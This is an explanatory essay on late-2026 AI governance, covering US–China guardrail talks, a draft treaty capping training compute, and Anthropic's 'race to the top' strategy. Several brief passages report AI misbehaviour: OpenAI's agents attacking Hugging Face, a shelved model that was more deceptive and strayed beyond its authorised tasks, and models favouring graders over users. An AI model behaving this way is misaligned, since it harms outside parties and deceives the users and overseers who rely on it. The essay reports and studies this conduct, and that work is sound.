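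A deadline alone has not led governments to agree on limits for AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, backed in September 2025 by more than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI uses and behaviours to forbid. With less than a month left, governments have not reached an agreement.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

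The United States and China, the two powers that matter most to any treaty, prefer to talk to each other. They held a dialogue on AI in September, while Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After that month's summit in Washington, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and planned further talks for November, though the Chinese statement gave few details (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

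On 19 November Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the meeting. The two leaders also agreed that people should stay in charge of military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither agreement limits frontier development. Still, an incident channel would help a later treaty by giving each side a first, low-risk test of whether the other reports honestly.

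### Draft treaties on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would start with the United States and China leading a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. They estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

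The draft limits how many arithmetic operations developers may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴, so the limit is below models that anyone can already download.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors watch the run.
- Below 10²², anyone can train freely.

To make this verifiable, the coalition would find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and ban clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. If each chip managed 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, a 16-chip cluster would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A secret project of that size could therefore train small models but would take a long time to break the main limit.

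A fixed cap on compute would become less restrictive over time, because better methods cut the operations needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. After 15 months, a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much as DeepSeek-R1's did. The draft therefore restricts research as well. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The research restriction is the draft's weakest point. The Soviet Union kept a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff secret for years, and an algorithm is much easier to hide than an anthrax plant.

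Outsiders would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, and as a last resort efforts to disrupt their projects. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These incentives are like the Montreal Protocol's but harsher, and they would work on almost any country except the United States and China, which have to found the coalition. China might find the terms attractive, since a freeze would keep its lag small and stop the United States from using its much larger stock of chips to pull ahead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would be giving up its lead. In mid-2025, they judged that neither government was worried enough to agree.

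Countries without frontier models would have a substantial role in such a treaty. Counting new chips at the source requires the cooperation of the Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese companies that make the chips or supply the machines and materials for them. The draft leaves room on its executive council for states with "specific leverage over AI development", so these companies' governments could ask for a seat before they share their factories' records. They could also avoid becoming a third competitor, which would end a pause by the two powers. The shared model that Leicht priced at $500 billion would be such a competitor, so a coalition could offer not to build it in return for a pause that it can verify.

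Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building and add limits later. The Paris Call and the incident channel could be the first steps. But the plan may be running out of time, because it mainly controls training and assumes the halt will come before any model can do much of the work of AI research. Once such models exist, the coalition would also have to control how people run them, which requires far more intrusive inspection. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has begun, the most dangerous activity is running existing models to improve their successors. A treaty that copied the 2025 draft would rely largely on its research ban to prevent this, and inspectors would find that ban the hardest part to enforce.

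## A cautious company near the frontier

A company can act without waiting for a treaty. Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a cautious developer can change the rest of the industry by example, and that it does this best from the front. Amodei calls this strategy the "race to the top". In his November essay, he defines it as showing that responsible practices are possible and then using "market-like forces" to spread them. He rejects a reading common among critics, that it means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

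The case for staying near the front has several steps:

- Governments listen to a company that can show them what the strongest models do.
- Researchers need strong models to study dangers that weak ones don't have.
- Good researchers and engineers want to work on the best systems, and some of them will pick the more careful of two leading companies.
- Customers buy the best product, and their money pays for the safety work.
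- Rivals copy whatever wins recruits, customers or public approval.

Copying a rival's policy also carries less legal risk than a joint promise. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that American antitrust law may discourage laboratories from agreeing to hold back, because regulators could treat the agreement as restricting output. A company that publishes its own policy and leaves rivals to copy it has not made an agreement with them.

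Anthropic has given different answers about how much of this requires being in the lead. After companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence in the autumn, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised the remark. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the remark better, but wrote that the strategy is "hugely more effective" at the frontier. By the end of November he was saying, in a footnote, that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

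### The first Claude

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just trained a chatbot more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He held it back for more safety testing, partly because he feared that releasing it would start a race, Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic* (*Time*, 2024). About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Perrigo thought the delay had probably cost the company billions of dollars, and in February 2026 Amodei called it "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

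The decision failed to slow rivals. It may have delayed the race by a few months, but no other company waited. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out after hearing rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic's model put pressure on a competitor even without being released.

The decision did earn Anthropic trust. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety thought Amodei more credible than other executives because he had given up money and fame. In July 2023 he testified to the US Senate about catastrophic risks, when Anthropic was the smallest and least well-funded of the frontier companies.

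### How safety frameworks spread

The best example of copying began on 19 September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards the company had to have in place before going beyond each one. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks. By February 2025, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had done so, and xAI had published a draft.

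Anthropic was well behind when it set this example. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic had no public model to match it until Claude 3 came out 356 days later, in March 2024. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy about halfway through that period.

Rivals had other reasons to write frameworks. The research group that later became METR had worked on the idea and was urging several developers to adopt it. Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and six did, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments also organised the meeting that led to the Seoul promise. Since then, California's SB 53 and similar state laws have made disclosure mandatory. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, takes some credit for those laws, which Anthropic supported. Anthropic probably gave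 OpenAI and Google DeepMind a template and a reason to hurry, while governments did more to bring in the companies that followed.

### What happens when a rival is less careful

The promises in these frameworks have weakened. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the rival.

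Anthropic replaced its policy in early 2026. Calvin says the new version drops the commitment to slow down or stop alone when the company can't show that the risk is acceptable. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that the company now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it thinks it is well ahead of its rivals.

A policy of waiting only when ahead is close to the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader can slow down for safety only by as much as it is ahead. Under such a policy, a company that is level with its rivals or behind them has no duty to wait. Anthropic's policy also lets the company judge for itself whether a lead of a few months is big enough to count.

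Calvin also objects that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. In 2024 Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned Perrigo that such voluntary policies "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". The companies still publish their frameworks, but Anthropic has dropped the promise that would have cost it most. It may now face more pressure to put profit first, because it listed its shares less than two weeks before Amodei's November essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

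### Embedded evaluators

The copying of embedded evaluators took about two months in 2026:

- On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the access of an employee. Within hours Altman wrote that this was a great idea and "we will do the same", as Grech (2026) records in *Dario Is Right*.
- On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. The company compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks.
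- On 16 November, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

OpenAI's programme for embedding outside evaluators is narrower than Altman promised. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, and they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may say so if OpenAI refuses. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four groups but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive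 than the access Altman had offered.

Altman's words are unusually direct evidence that he was copying Anthropic. But OpenAI presented the November programme as a way to meet its commitment under the White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. It had other reasons too. Its own agents had attacked Hugging Face over the summer, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that problem, which arose much earlier in development. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already let METR examine their strongest internal models in those months. OpenAI would therefore probably have brought in some outside evaluators without Anthropic's example. But that example did lead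 OpenAI to make a stronger promise, which it has so far only partly kept.

Anthropic's version has limits as well. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company further from the frontier would have fewer such secrets, so it could probably let evaluators publish more.

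OpenAI has set an example too, since it published its perplexity figures before Anthropic did.

### Recruits and customers

Amodei's main evidence that setting an example works is that rivals become interested in a practice once recruits say it drew them to Anthropic. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to explain this to the companies they turned down.

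This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the company that benefits from the story, and it shows interest, not adoption. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but sees a flaw. People who want a job at Anthropic know they should admire its practices, so they may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them, giving the rival a false impression. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

A company can recruit without leading, at least at the start. Amodei and six senior colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them, well before the company had a product. A company that falls behind will probably lose candidates gradually. Suppose 100 people have offers from a careful company and a faster one, and the pay they would give up for the careful company's practices is spread evenly from nothing to $500,000 a year. If the careful company pays $100,000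 less, 80 of them choose it. If weak sales force it to pay $400,000 less, 20 still do, and the faster company hears from those 20 why they turned it down.

There is less evidence that customers reward caution. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money". Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that by August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. But customers may be paying for a model that writes good code, whatever its safeguards. In at least one area caution costs Anthropic sales. Amodei said in October that the company's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals cite them as a reason not to buy Claude (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*).

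### Governments and research

Anthropic had the most influence on governments when it had something new to show them. Amodei credits Claude Mythos Preview with proving that AI models matter to national security, and says many policymakers and rival companies have since moved towards positions Anthropic had held for years. A company six months behind couldn't have given that warning, because another developer would already have built a model with the same skills.

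The White House still disagreed with Amodei even though his company was in the lead. Two days after his September essay, Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy", Grech reports. A leading company that asks for restraint also invites suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. A trailing company would face similar suspicion because a slower race would help it catch up.

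Researchers can learn some of how powerful AI goes wrong without building it, if a developer gives them access. OpenAI gave access to Apollo Research, which has no frontier model, and their joint work showed that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what users ask for. So the argument that nobody can study these failures without building powerful AI is too strong, but a company that builds its own models doesn't have to ask for access.

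A cautious company doesn't need the newest model for most purposes. In September Amodei called the models of the time "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. A developer that reached the same level six months later could study much the same failures. It would miss any new failures that had appeared in more advanced models by then, and the leading developers might ignore findings about models they had already replaced.

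### What caution has cost

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

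OpenAI therefore lost a release and perhaps a month or two, but stayed near the frontier. Its own tests and the Hugging Face attack are enough to explain the decision. There is no sign that OpenAI was imitating Anthropic, or that another company held back a model because OpenAI had.

Anthropic gave up more by withholding Mythos Preview. Amodei thinks it probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping models of that class from the public for about four months, until stronger protections against hacking were ready. By October, Anthropic was saying that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders had several months with Mythos before then, which was the point of the delay. Mowshowitz says some of Anthropic's sacrifices were partly forced on it, in ways outsiders can't always see.

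In 2026, delays of one to four months didn't push either company out of the leading group. The 2022 decision did far more damage, because it gave a rival the chance to define a new market.

### Speeding everyone up

Many critics would accept that rivals copy Anthropic and still think the world would be better off without it at the frontier, because a leader also speeds up the field. Amodei concedes that leaders have this effect. Some people who dealt with Anthropic in 2022 and 2023 believed it would keep up with the frontier privately but release only second-best models, to avoid pushing others forward. Accounts of what its leaders said conflict. If that was the policy, Anthropic deliberately held back its releases until March 2024, when Claude 3 beat GPT-4 on some measures.

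Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better practices, and draws others into both. He considers Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks this is a poor trade-off, especially since a company in second place can also set an example. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a moral objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), arguing that anyone who builds superintelligence because others would do it less safely has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice.

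Amodei replies that the risk depends on how people build AI, that others would build it anyway, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He also lists sacrifices Anthropic has made, including supporting state safety laws and refusing to sell to companies controlled from China. These sacrifices answer the charge that Anthropic never gives anything up, but they don't show that its safety gains outweigh its acceleration of AI, and nobody has measured either.

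Holding second place also does little to relieve competitive pressure if the company stays close to the leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close runner-up makes the leader cut its precautions, so a company one month behind would add nearly as much pressure as a leader does. It would have to fall further back to relieve that pressure, and it is unclear how much influence it would still have from there.

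### How far behind is too far

Nobody has tested this directly, so the last column of the table is conjecture.

| Source of influence | What has happened | Lag at which it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Warning governments of a new danger | Mythos Preview did this as the first model of its kind | Almost any |
| Customers | They can switch easily, and may not pay for caution | 3 to 6 months, unless the company is cheaper |
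| Practices that rivals copy | Frameworks spread from a company that took 356 days to match GPT-4 | 6 to 9 months |
| Research | Outside groups have produced useful findings when given access | 6 to 12 months, or longer with access to leaders' models |
| Advice to governments | Amodei testified to the Senate while his company trailed | A year or more |
| Recruits | Anthropic hired from OpenAI before it had a product | No fixed point |

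The estimate for copied practices adjusts the 2023 case for today's faster progress. METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI could handle doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a lag of 356 days (11.7 months) meant the leader could handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as the follower could (2^(11.7/7) ≈ 3.2). A follower falls that far behind in about nine months if the doubling time is 5.5 months, or six and a half months if it is 3.9.

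The calculation assumes that rivals respond to the gap in ability, but they may care more about losing staff or being embarrassed. Anthropic in 2023 was also a young company that people expected to catch up, and investors kept funding the attempt. A company that had announced it would stay nine months behind might find it harder to raise money and hire, even with the same models.
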